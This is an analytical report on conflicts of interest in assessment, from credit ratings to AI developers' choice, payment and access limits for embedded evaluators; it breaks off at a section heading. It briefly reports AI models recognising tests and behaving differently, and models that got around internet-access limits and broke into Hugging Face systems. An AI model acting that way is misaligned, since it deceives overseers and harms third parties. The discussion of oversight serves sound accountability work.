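Unlike the established election observers, many assessors get their income from the people they assess. A company that wants to sell bonds pays an agency to rate them, a driver pays a garage to test the car's exhaust, and a factory may pay the auditor who inspects it for a foreign buyer. This arrangement is usually called issuer-pays, after the companies that issue the bonds.

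Rating agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. The two largest American agencies, Moody's and Standard and Poor's, switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites cheap photocopying as a likely reason, since it let investors share ratings without paying. An AI evaluator that publishes its reports has the same problem. Readers can use a report for free, while the developer has money and a reason to want a good result.

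Payment by the client encourages both shopping and catering, but shopping works even if every assessor is honest.

### Shopping among honest assessors

Suppose that assessors are honest but imprecise, and that each has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe product by mistake. The client asks one assessor after another, says nothing about the failures and stops at the first pass. Let *p* be the chance that a single assessor passes the product and *n* the number of assessors the client is willing to ask. If their mistakes are independent, all *n* fail the product with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

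chance of a pass = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each assessor independently has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe product, a client willing to ask up to three assessors will get a pass 49% of the time, and one willing to ask up to five will get it 67% of the time, even if no assessor lies or lowers a standard.

To see how this affects readers, suppose also that half of all products are safe, an assessor passes a safe product 90% of the time, and every client tries again after a failure.

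| Tries allowed | Unsafe products that get a pass | Safe products among all that pass | Safe products among those that pass only on the last try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% | 7% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% | 0.1% |

A reader who sees a pass and assumes it was the only attempt will put the chance that the product is safe at 82%. If clients can try up to five times, the chance is actually 60%. Disclosing the number of attempts lets the reader correct for this. The chance is still 82% after a pass on the first attempt, but only 7% after a pass on the third, because safe products rarely fail twice. A client that had to disclose its failures would gain nothing by continuing to shop for a pass, since a late pass would make its product look worse than one nobody has assessed.

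The formula overstates the danger of shopping for a lenient assessor if assessors tend to make the same mistakes. Assessors who run identical tests on information from the same developer may all miss the same problem or all catch it, in which case trying a second one adds little to the developer's chance of a favorable result. Shopping helps the developer most when assessors use different methods.

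Shopping for a favorable assessor also helps the client more when the product is hard to judge. If the product is so simple that all assessors give it the same score, the client gains nothing by shopping. But suppose each score equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. A client that publishes the best of three scores then overstates the quality, on average, by 0.85 of the errors' standard deviation. A reader who knows there were three scores can subtract that amount.

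Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) built a fuller model on this idea. In their model, rating agencies report honestly, but as assets become more complex, issuers shop around more for ratings, and the published ratings become systematically too high. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) point out in *The Credit Ratings Game* that this result depends on investors not correcting for the shopping.

Investors often could not have corrected for ratings shopping. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledged in 2008 that there was a lot of it and said, "What the market doesn't know is who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired". Readers of AI assessments are in much the same position. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

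### When leniency pays the assessor

A simplified example shows the incentive to cater to clients. An assessor has *k* clients, each worth the same amount, and finds a serious problem at one of them. It will lose that client if it is strict, but a lenient verdict lets it keep all of them unless someone exposes the leniency, which happens with probability *q*. Exposure makes the assessor's approval worthless, so every client leaves.

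A strict assessor therefore loses one client, while a lenient one loses *q* × *k* clients on average. Strictness is the better choice only if *q* is greater than 1/*k*. For an assessor with 100 clients, any chance of exposure above 1% is enough. This is the usual argument for relying on reputation, since no single client is worth the risk of exposure.

The argument weakens if other clients hear about the strict verdict and leave too. If a fraction *f* of them do, strictness pays only if:

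*q* > (1 + *f* × (*k* − 1)) / *k*

| Number of clients | Chance of exposure needed if only the failed client leaves | Chance needed if half the others leave too |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 6 | 17% | 58% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% |

Having many clients protects an assessor's independence only if those clients tolerate strictness. If half of them would leave over strict assessments, even an assessor with 100 clients profits more from honesty than from leniency only when leniency has a better than even chance of being exposed.

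An evaluator that works only for frontier developers can't have many clients. Six is a plausible number, since six companies signed the White House accord in September. With six clients, the evaluator would need a chance of exposure, *q*, somewhere between 17% and 58%. The real chance may well be lower. If an unsafe model did visible harm one time in five, and investigators traced half of those cases back to the lenient report, *q* would be 10%.

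Real clients also differ in size. An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer would lose that income by failing the developer, so the threshold is at least 50% however many small clients it has. A nonprofit such as METR, which refuses developers' money, would instead lose access to models and staff. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

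The illustration omits several things that favour strictness, such as conscience, legal liability and donors who admire harsh reports. It also omits delay, which favours leniency because a strict assessor loses the client now, while a lenient one may not be exposed until years later.

Assuming that exposure costs an assessor all its clients probably exaggerates the penalty. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, which also led to new rules for company audits. But Bolton and colleagues note that nothing similar happened to the rating agencies after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Regulations oblige many investors to use ratings from approved agencies, so issuers had few alternatives. If exposure costs an assessor only half its clients, the minimum chance of exposure needed to make strictness pay doubles. With six clients, the 17% threshold rises to 33%,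 and the 58% threshold rises to 117%, which is impossible to reach, so strictness would never pay in that case.

### Shopping and catering together

Bolton and colleagues model both problems together. An agency receives a private signal about whether an investment is good or bad, and proposes a rating. The issuer then decides whether to pay for the rating and publish it. No issuer buys a bad rating, so an agency that truthfully reports a bad signal earns nothing. An agency that gives a good rating despite a bad signal collects the fee, but loses its future business if the investment defaults and investors find out it lied. The agency therefore inflates the rating whenever the fee is larger than the expected loss from exposure.

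The fee depends on how many investors take ratings at face value. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's motives and ignore an inflated rating, so the issuer will pay for one only if there are enough trusting investors to sell to. The model therefore predicts most inflation in boom years, when more investors are trusting and few investments fail. Bolton and colleagues cite supporting research, which found that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom.

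Adding a second agency can make matters worse even if both are honest. When the only agency gives a bad rating, the issuer has no good rating to publish. With two agencies whose signals sometimes differ, it can publish the good rating and withhold the bad one, and trusting investors then buy too much. In the model, one honest agency produces more total benefit than two honest agencies, though two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings. This result requires a fairly large share of trusting investors, because issuers would gain nothing by withholding a rating if every investor understood that they could do so.

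The outcome improves a great deal if issuers have to buy both ratings, because each agency then gets its fee whatever it reports and the issuer can't hide either rating.

In 2008 the three main rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge in advance for their initial analysis of certain products. In the model, an advance fee removes an agency's motive to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for a better rating because they can leave a bad one unpublished. To end this, every rating would have to be published, and even then issuers might still sound out agencies informally. An agency that is paid regardless of its rating also has less reason to work carefully, so Bolton and colleagues want someone to check its methods.

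Like the advance fee, OpenAI's promise that assessors' pay never depends on their results covers only the current job. An assessor may still worry about whether OpenAI will hire it again.

### Standard and Poor's ratings after 1974

Moody's began charging issuers four years before Standard and Poor's did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After Standard and Poor's began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the economy or in the bonds should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why the difference disappeared.

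The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. It reduced the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, a saving of about $51,000 a year at the time. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only for bonds that would probably bring in higher fees or that had lower credit quality, which is the pattern catering would produce.

A later study, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), gives a different explanation for the same increase. It found that after the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that charged investors. The more optimistic ratings also went to companies that later made higher profits. The study suggests that a contract between agency and issuer encourages the issuer to share private information, some of which is good news.

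Rating agencies may have learned more from their paying clients and also given the largest of them the benefit of the doubt. The evidence that ratings rose is strong, but the later study makes it doubtful that leniency explains all of the increase.

The best argument for issuer-pays is that paying clients may reveal more. But an AI developer can share information without paying the assessor, as Anthropic did for METR's October assessment.

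### Fitch's growth and the quality of ratings

For most of the twentieth century Moody's and Standard & Poor's had little competition. Then a smaller agency, Fitch, grew quickly through mergers. In the typical industry it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded between 1995 and 2006.

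Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and Standard and Poor's gave higher ratings. A typical increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation, or about 14 percentage points) was associated with an upgrade of one step, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. The estimate falls to one in nine after adjustments for each company's finances and other fixed characteristics. The effect was stronger for companies with a lot of debt, which have more reason to care about their ratings.

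The ratings also became less informative. They explained less of the variation in the interest rates investors demanded, and they were worse at separating companies that would default from those that would not. In one version of the analysis, in industries where Fitch's share was low, companies with a speculative rating (below BBB) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a better rating. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

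Ratings shopping is an unlikely cause. Moody's and Standard and Poor's rate almost every publicly issued American corporate bond, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't avoid a bad rating by refusing to pay for it. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, and so gave it less reason to protect that reputation. A third agency also lets dissatisfied clients take their business elsewhere.

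Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They used the same measure of competition and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. They suggest that Fitch may have grown in industries where ratings would have been high anyway. Becker and Milbourn had anticipated this objection. They found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's profits or borrowing, and their results for rating levels were similar when they tried other ways to rule out the problem. These checks cannot exclude every hidden difference between industries. But a null result on the level of ratings does not by itself explain why ratings predicted default less well where Fitch was strong.

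Studies of other kinds of ratings suggest that the effect of competition depends on the new competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016. Standard and Poor's and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

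Competition seems to have helped in insurance. A.M. Best was the only agency rating insurers until Standard and Poor's entered the market, and Becker and Milbourn cite research that found ratings were more informative afterwards. Standard and Poor's demanded more of an insurer than A.M. Best did for a similar grade, and the insurers that sought a second rating were better than average for their grade. Like Hyde's honest governments, they accepted a test that weaker rivals would avoid. Competition can raise standards if strong clients want to stand out and the audience knows which assessor is strict.

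### Vehicle tests and factory audits

A driver who takes a car for an emissions test wants it to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage tests it. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to have this effect where rules limit price competition, because a garage that can't charge less can still offer an easier test.

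Garages have thousands of customers, so the simple 1/*k* rule would predict strict testing. The rule fails here because it assumes that clients abandon an assessor after someone exposes it as lenient. A driver who hears that a garage passes everyone has a reason to go there. When the client alone chooses the assessor and nobody else cares which one it was, a reputation for leniency brings in business, and only the authorities can penalize the assessor for it. AI evaluation would have the same weakness if customers and officials asked only whether a developer had hired an auditor, not which one.

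Factory audits have a more demanding audience, because a clothing or electronics brand may want to know about dangerous conditions at a supplier before a journalist finds them. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did.

Auditors also reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, and less experienced or less trained teams reported fewer than others. Repeat visitors may have grown friendly with the managers, or the factories may have fixed the problems found last time. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also differ from the rest in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of payment as well as an experiment could. One such experiment, in Gujarat, India, changed how pollution auditors were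 assigned and paid.

### When reputation restrains leniency

Rating agencies do not always give bad verdicts when issuers pay them. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison, which found strong evidence that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and Standard and Poor's between 1997 and 2002, when Fitch was only beginning to gain market share. The two agencies could expect decades of profitable business if investors kept trusting them, and a former Moody's executive called the company's track record its "bread and butter".

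The rating agencies were rating corporate bonds, which outsiders can check to some extent. Large companies publish their accounts, and an agency can rate a bond from those alone. Structured products, which are bundles of mortgages and other loans, were different because issuers could avoid a rating by withholding information about the loans. A few banks also arranged most of the deals. In one official sample of subprime mortgage securities, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business.

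Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006 as this market grew. From 2007, the agencies had to downgrade many of the securities. Bolton and colleagues quote an email in which an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". They also cite research showing that the agencies had rated large issuers' products more favourably.

Some of the bad ratings were honest mistakes, because the agencies had little historical data on subprime loans. But the same companies worked in both markets, so their character can't explain why reputation seemed to restrain them in one and not the other. The structured market had fewer clients and more complex products, and outsiders had less information for checking ratings.

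The speed of feedback also matters. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts. Other researchers had found that competition among analysts had good effects. Analysts make short-term forecasts that investors can soon check, and the investors who use their research indirectly pay them. A bond may take ten or twenty years to mature, and until then nobody can be sure whether its first rating was right.

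The value of future business also changes over time. In a two-period version of their model, Bolton and colleagues find that a rating agency stays honest only if its expected future profits outweigh what it could make now by inflating ratings. That is more likely at the start of a boom than at the end. AI evaluation is growing fast, so an evaluator that expects years of work has a good reason to protect its reputation, at least for now.

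Some verdicts on AI are also easy to check. An evaluator that missed an obvious danger in a released model could look careless within days. Verdicts on unreleased models or a company's internal procedures are harder to check, much like ratings of mortgage bundles, because the developer controls the information and mistakes may never come to light. A good record on released models is therefore only weak evidence that an evaluator will be as strict about what happens inside the company.

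## How AI developers choose, pay and befriend their evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose six organisations to assess them from close up. One of them, METR, works with both companies.

### The choices of September to November 2026

Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. On 18 September Anthropic announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. This includes attacking models to find their weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. On 15 October Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's and was also working with SecureBio. It was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, best known for hosting open AI models. The six-person METR team received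 company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI signed up four evaluators and announced them together on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own task:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
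- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

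### Who pays the evaluators

| Evaluator | Chosen by | Who pays | Other ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic and OpenAI | Foundations and individual donors; a little from the European AI Office | Free use of models; advice on developers' safety policies |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Large user of Anthropic's products; helps clients adopt AI |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Generally the party it works for | Joint research with OpenAI; sells a monitoring tool |
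| Transluce | OpenAI | Donors, including employees of OpenAI and Anthropic | May accept free computing |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Investors, including Anthropic in 2025 | Reported takeover interest from OpenAI |

METR has the strictest rule on money. It refuses funding from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute.

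Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that employees of Anthropic gave 32% of the group's revenue in 2025 and employees of OpenAI gave 6%, all as unconditional gifts from personal funds. The group had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, holds no equity in developers, and excludes anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating it. The published percentages leave out donors who had already left a developer, some of whom may still own shares in it.

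These donations might make Transluce reluctant to criticise Anthropic, but its embedded work is at OpenAI. A third of its income came from people who work for OpenAI's main competitor, so OpenAI would have more reason than the public to complain of bias.

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should charge for their work, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says it generally asks for a fair market price. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Under these rules, as under OpenAI's promise about assessors' pay, an evaluator can still hope for another contract.

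Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it admitted that pooled or government money would be better but said that neither existed yet. The fee is probably a weak motive for leniency. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, and Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a stronger motive.

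### Four ways to make a friendly choice

A developer that wanted an easy assessment could pick an evaluator known to be lenient, drop one that had criticised it, divide the work so that no evaluator sees the whole, or hire a firm it does other business with. So far there is little sign of developers picking lenient evaluators or dropping critical ones. OpenAI has divided the work, though perhaps for good reasons, and both companies have chosen evaluators that have other commercial ties to them.

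It is hard to explain Anthropic's choice of METR as a search for a lenient evaluator. METR publicly criticized the reasoning in one of Anthropic's risk reports in May, and five months later METR staff had desks at Anthropic. However, METR had agreed that the risk was very low, so Anthropic was not inviting in an evaluator that considered its models dangerous. Nobody outside the companies knows which other evaluators they considered or why they rejected them. Researchers who study monitor shopping by governments lack the same information.

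No frontier developer is known to have replaced an evaluator for criticising it. OpenAI's choice of evaluators has been fairly consistent. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, it named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside testers of its o3 model. METR and Apollo were among the four it chose in 2026. Pattern Labs was not, but it specialises in security, and the new assessments are mainly about whether models behave as intended.

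In early December, Apollo said publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). A better test will come when the four-month pilot ends. If OpenAI renews it, that will be some evidence that the company tolerates criticism. If it doesn't, outsiders will struggle to tell why, because a developer can let a short contract expire without having to dismiss the evaluator.

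The four groups' different skills could innocently explain why OpenAI divided the work among them, but none of their four tasks includes putting the findings together. Suppose Transluce finds that the company's tests often miss deception, and METR finds a few signs of deception in one training run. Each finding might look manageable in its own report, but together they would suggest that the signs METR found are only a fraction of the total. METR's earlier work shows that a broader assessment is possible. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, and it assessed whole companies instead of single models.

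Accenture is the clearest case of an evaluator with other business at stake. Stanciuc reports that it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it also earns money by helping clients adopt AI. If it found a serious danger in Anthropic's models, it would have to explain to those clients, and to its own programmers, why they should keep using them. The evaluators' open letter, which came out on the same day as the partnership, said that an embedded evaluator should do no other significant business with a frontier developer, a condition Accenture doesn't meet. Its business gives it a reason to be lenient, but it has no record as an embedded evaluator yet, so nobody can say whether it will be.

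Goodfire has ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". That seems fair, and it makes Goodfire more of a supplier than an assessor. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, so a developer could have a financial stake in the firm that examines its closest competitor.

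Some conflicts of interest involve no payment. METR (2025) has helped AI companies develop their safety policies. When it later reviews how a company manages risk under such a policy, it may be judging its own advice. Apollo has a similar problem at OpenAI, where it previously helped test the company's methods for preventing scheming. In both cases, the evaluator learned things from the earlier work that a newcomer would need months to learn.

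### Job offers, former colleagues and shared offices

The AI Evaluator Forum, the association of twelve organisations behind the September letter, has an independence standard called AEF-1. Its checklist covers whether anyone working on an evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that this misses people who have just left a developer, have recently consulted for one or are hoping to join one. Scientific journals usually look further back, and PNAS, for instance, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

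Bak-Coleman gives an example of each gap:

- One of the people who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded a "no" for simultaneous employment.
- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.
- A researcher who had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and whom OpenAI credits as a contributor to its published safety document for GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

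The job talks are the most worrying of these, because the evaluator could gain personally by pleasing Anthropic. Bak-Coleman learned of them from METR's own disclosures, so METR told its readers about them even though the checklist failed. The former OpenAI employee is a more ambiguous case. People who have worked at a developer may sympathise with old colleagues, but they also know where problems are likely to be and which explanations to distrust. A rule that kept them all out for four years would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. OpenAI's protocols for its four evaluators provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

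Social ties are harder to regulate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes an earlier METR report, which disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that METR worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some developers' staff. Gyges flatly denies that METR is a meaningful check, and argues that it would probably have to withdraw if it had to be as independent of Anthropic as an accountant must be of an audited company. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit, for example, would normally have a conflict of interest.

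Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff are supposed to write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applies this test to METR and the rest of the field. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. One METR board member used to advise Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another member of the Forum, has worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, which runs pooled funds that support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell.

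The comparison with a charity set up to defend oil companies has some force, but most of this money comes from people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and a donor who fears disaster may want evaluators to be harsh. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", and so has less reason to count this as a safeguard. The map of connections shows that conflicts of interest are common, but nobody has yet compared the verdicts of closely connected evaluators with those of more distant ones. The nearest evidence comes from factory inspections, where auditors reported fewer violations at places they had visited before.

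### The risk of a monoculture

These ties can make evaluators more alike, even if they never make any of them lenient. In 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group and a member of the Forum, warned of a monoculture in AI evaluation. Evaluators that share funders, offices, training and ideas about which risks matter are likely to overlook the same things.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of four evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If they use the same tests and assumptions and therefore always make the same mistakes, it is still 20%. The second audience would be relying on one evaluator while believing it had four. OpenAI's choices give less protection than this example suggests, because its four evaluators mostly look at different things.

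Kalkar and colleagues worry about capture by ideology as well as by industry. They think the current arrangements concentrate on catastrophic risks and on the models themselves, and neglect ordinary harms from how businesses use them, for example to screen job applicants. Their own organisations would benefit from a broader market for evaluation, but the choices made in autumn 2026 largely support their view, since most of the announced work is about whether models will be deceptive or escape their developers' control. An evaluator could answer those questions honestly and still leave a developer's other problems unexamined.

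### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

An older dispute involved an evaluator that was late to disclose a developer's funding. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of original, extremely difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. The best models of the time solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it had not known.

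Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and owned them. OpenAI could also see most of the solutions, and had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on them. Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's funding until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that the group had made a mistake and said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

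No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the promise. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The gap between that and the earlier 25% score doesn't prove that anyone cheated because, as Epoch pointed out, OpenAI might have used more computing power and the two tests used different sets of problems. But the secrecy had already done harm, because people who read about the 25% score couldn't allow for a conflict of interest they didn't know about. Epoch then began to set aside problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, which is a better protection than a promise because it makes cheating harder.

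### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Most of the evidence so far concerns motives, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured what some developers did when they could choose which results to publish. It examined Chatbot Arena, a public website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes, and developers quote the ranking in their advertising.

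The study analyzed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. It identified 27 private versions from Meta alone in the weeks before the company released its Llama 4 models.

Part of the advantage is luck. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which received scores 17 points apart, with other models ranked between them. A developer that publishes the higher of two such scores gains without improving anything. The effect grows with the number of attempts. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed errors, the best score would on average overstate their quality by about two standard deviations of those errors.

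Meta's versions weren't identical, so testing them also helped Meta find a better model. The website made this its main defence, replying that private tests help developers learn what people prefer. It added that any developer could submit models and that the study contained mistakes. Cohere, which led the study, also develops models that compete in the ranking. But the Llama 4 launch added to the doubts, because Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower.

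Chatbot Arena measures popularity, not safety, and developers were choosing among their own models, not among evaluators. But picking the best of several results inflates the score just as it does in ratings shopping, and the remedy in both cases is to disclose every attempt. The case also shows that large developers will select favourable results when the rules allow it and a good score is worth money. There is no evidence that a frontier developer has done this with safety evaluations, but without a public list of the evaluations that developers commission, there might be no evidence even if one had.

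### The case for letting developers choose

Developers can reasonably answer many of these complaints by pointing out that few organisations can do the work. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, and six METR employees are already at Anthropic. Gyges rightly considers this too few to check a company of Anthropic's size, but most alternatives would have even fewer people with the right experience. When METR moved in, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A regulator that drew names at random from a longer list might choose evaluators who have no ties to Anthropic but don't know what to look for.

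Continuity also has value, because an evaluator that has tested several generations of a developer's models has experience a newcomer lacks and can notice when a new model departs from the trend. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 that compared it with OpenAI's other recent models.

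The developers' best argument is that the evaluators they chose have criticised them in public, which captured evaluators probably wouldn't have done. METR did so before Anthropic gave it desks, and Apollo complained about OpenAI while Apollo's staff were still working there. But a complaint about a survey or a narrowed pilot harms a developer far less than a finding that a model is too dangerous to use would, so these complaints don't show whether the evaluators would report such a finding.

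The shortage of skilled evaluators also depends partly on where the money goes. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least $2 billion to build capacity that barely exists today. Anthropic could have offered its half to a common fund for someone else to distribute, and invited other developers to join. That would have taken longer to arrange, but it would have helped create the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer.

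## How developers control access, time and publication

A developer can get a mild report even from a strict evaluator by limiting what the evaluator can find out or publish. Suppose a developer's own tests point to problems in two of ten areas of risk, and it asks an evaluator to examine only the other eight. The evaluator works carefully and finds nothing serious. The verdict fits the evidence the evaluator had, so it is not lenient, but it will mislead anyone who takes it as a judgement on the whole model. Kelley's method of comparing an observer group's findings with its verdict would not detect the problem, because both would be favourable.

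### The questions, the model version and the depth of access

METR's first task at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest using reinforcement learning. METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. It may learn a great deal about misbehaviour there, but it can't conclude that OpenAI's other runs are free of it. It also can't say that the largest run was the right one to examine without seeing enough of the others to compare.

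The version of the model that evaluators test also matters. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, at different stages of training. Later training can add abilities or change behaviour, so an evaluator that tested only an early checkpoint can't vouch for the model the public gets. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. This solves the problem only if the testers had time to repeat their work on the final candidates.

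Testing only the final version of a model can miss problems that arise earlier in development. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got around limits on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Apollo Research argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier.

How far an evaluator can trust the behaviour it sees depends on how much access the developer gives it. Some models recognise when they are being tested and act differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. An evaluator that can only send prompts and read answers can't tell whether a model generally behaves well or does so only because it has recognised the test. Records of the model's reasoning and of its ordinary use inside the company would help the evaluator judge this.

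Evaluators working in a developer's offices may still lack the access they need. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They could study the records they received but could not test an explanation by putting the model back in a similar situation.

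### The number of days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. Someone who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months, and said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Automation does let an evaluator run more trials in a week. The number of trials matters most for rare failures, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of tasks and the evaluator runs *n* independent trials, then:

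chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks. An evaluator with time for 300 trials has a 26% chance of seeing it, and one with time for 3,000 has a 95% chance. If neither sees a failure, both can truthfully write "we observed no misbehaviour". But with 95% confidence, the first can say only that the failure rate is below about 1%, and the second that it is below about 0.1%. If a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a day, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 daily failures.

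Automation helps less with failures nobody has thought of. An evaluator needs time to notice something odd, ask about it and design a new test. METR and Redwood had so much material to cover in their six days at OpenAI that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Assessors can still find problems in a short visit. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses nobody had known about. The visit was too short to show that METR had found most of the system's flaws.

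### What Anthropic and OpenAI sought in October

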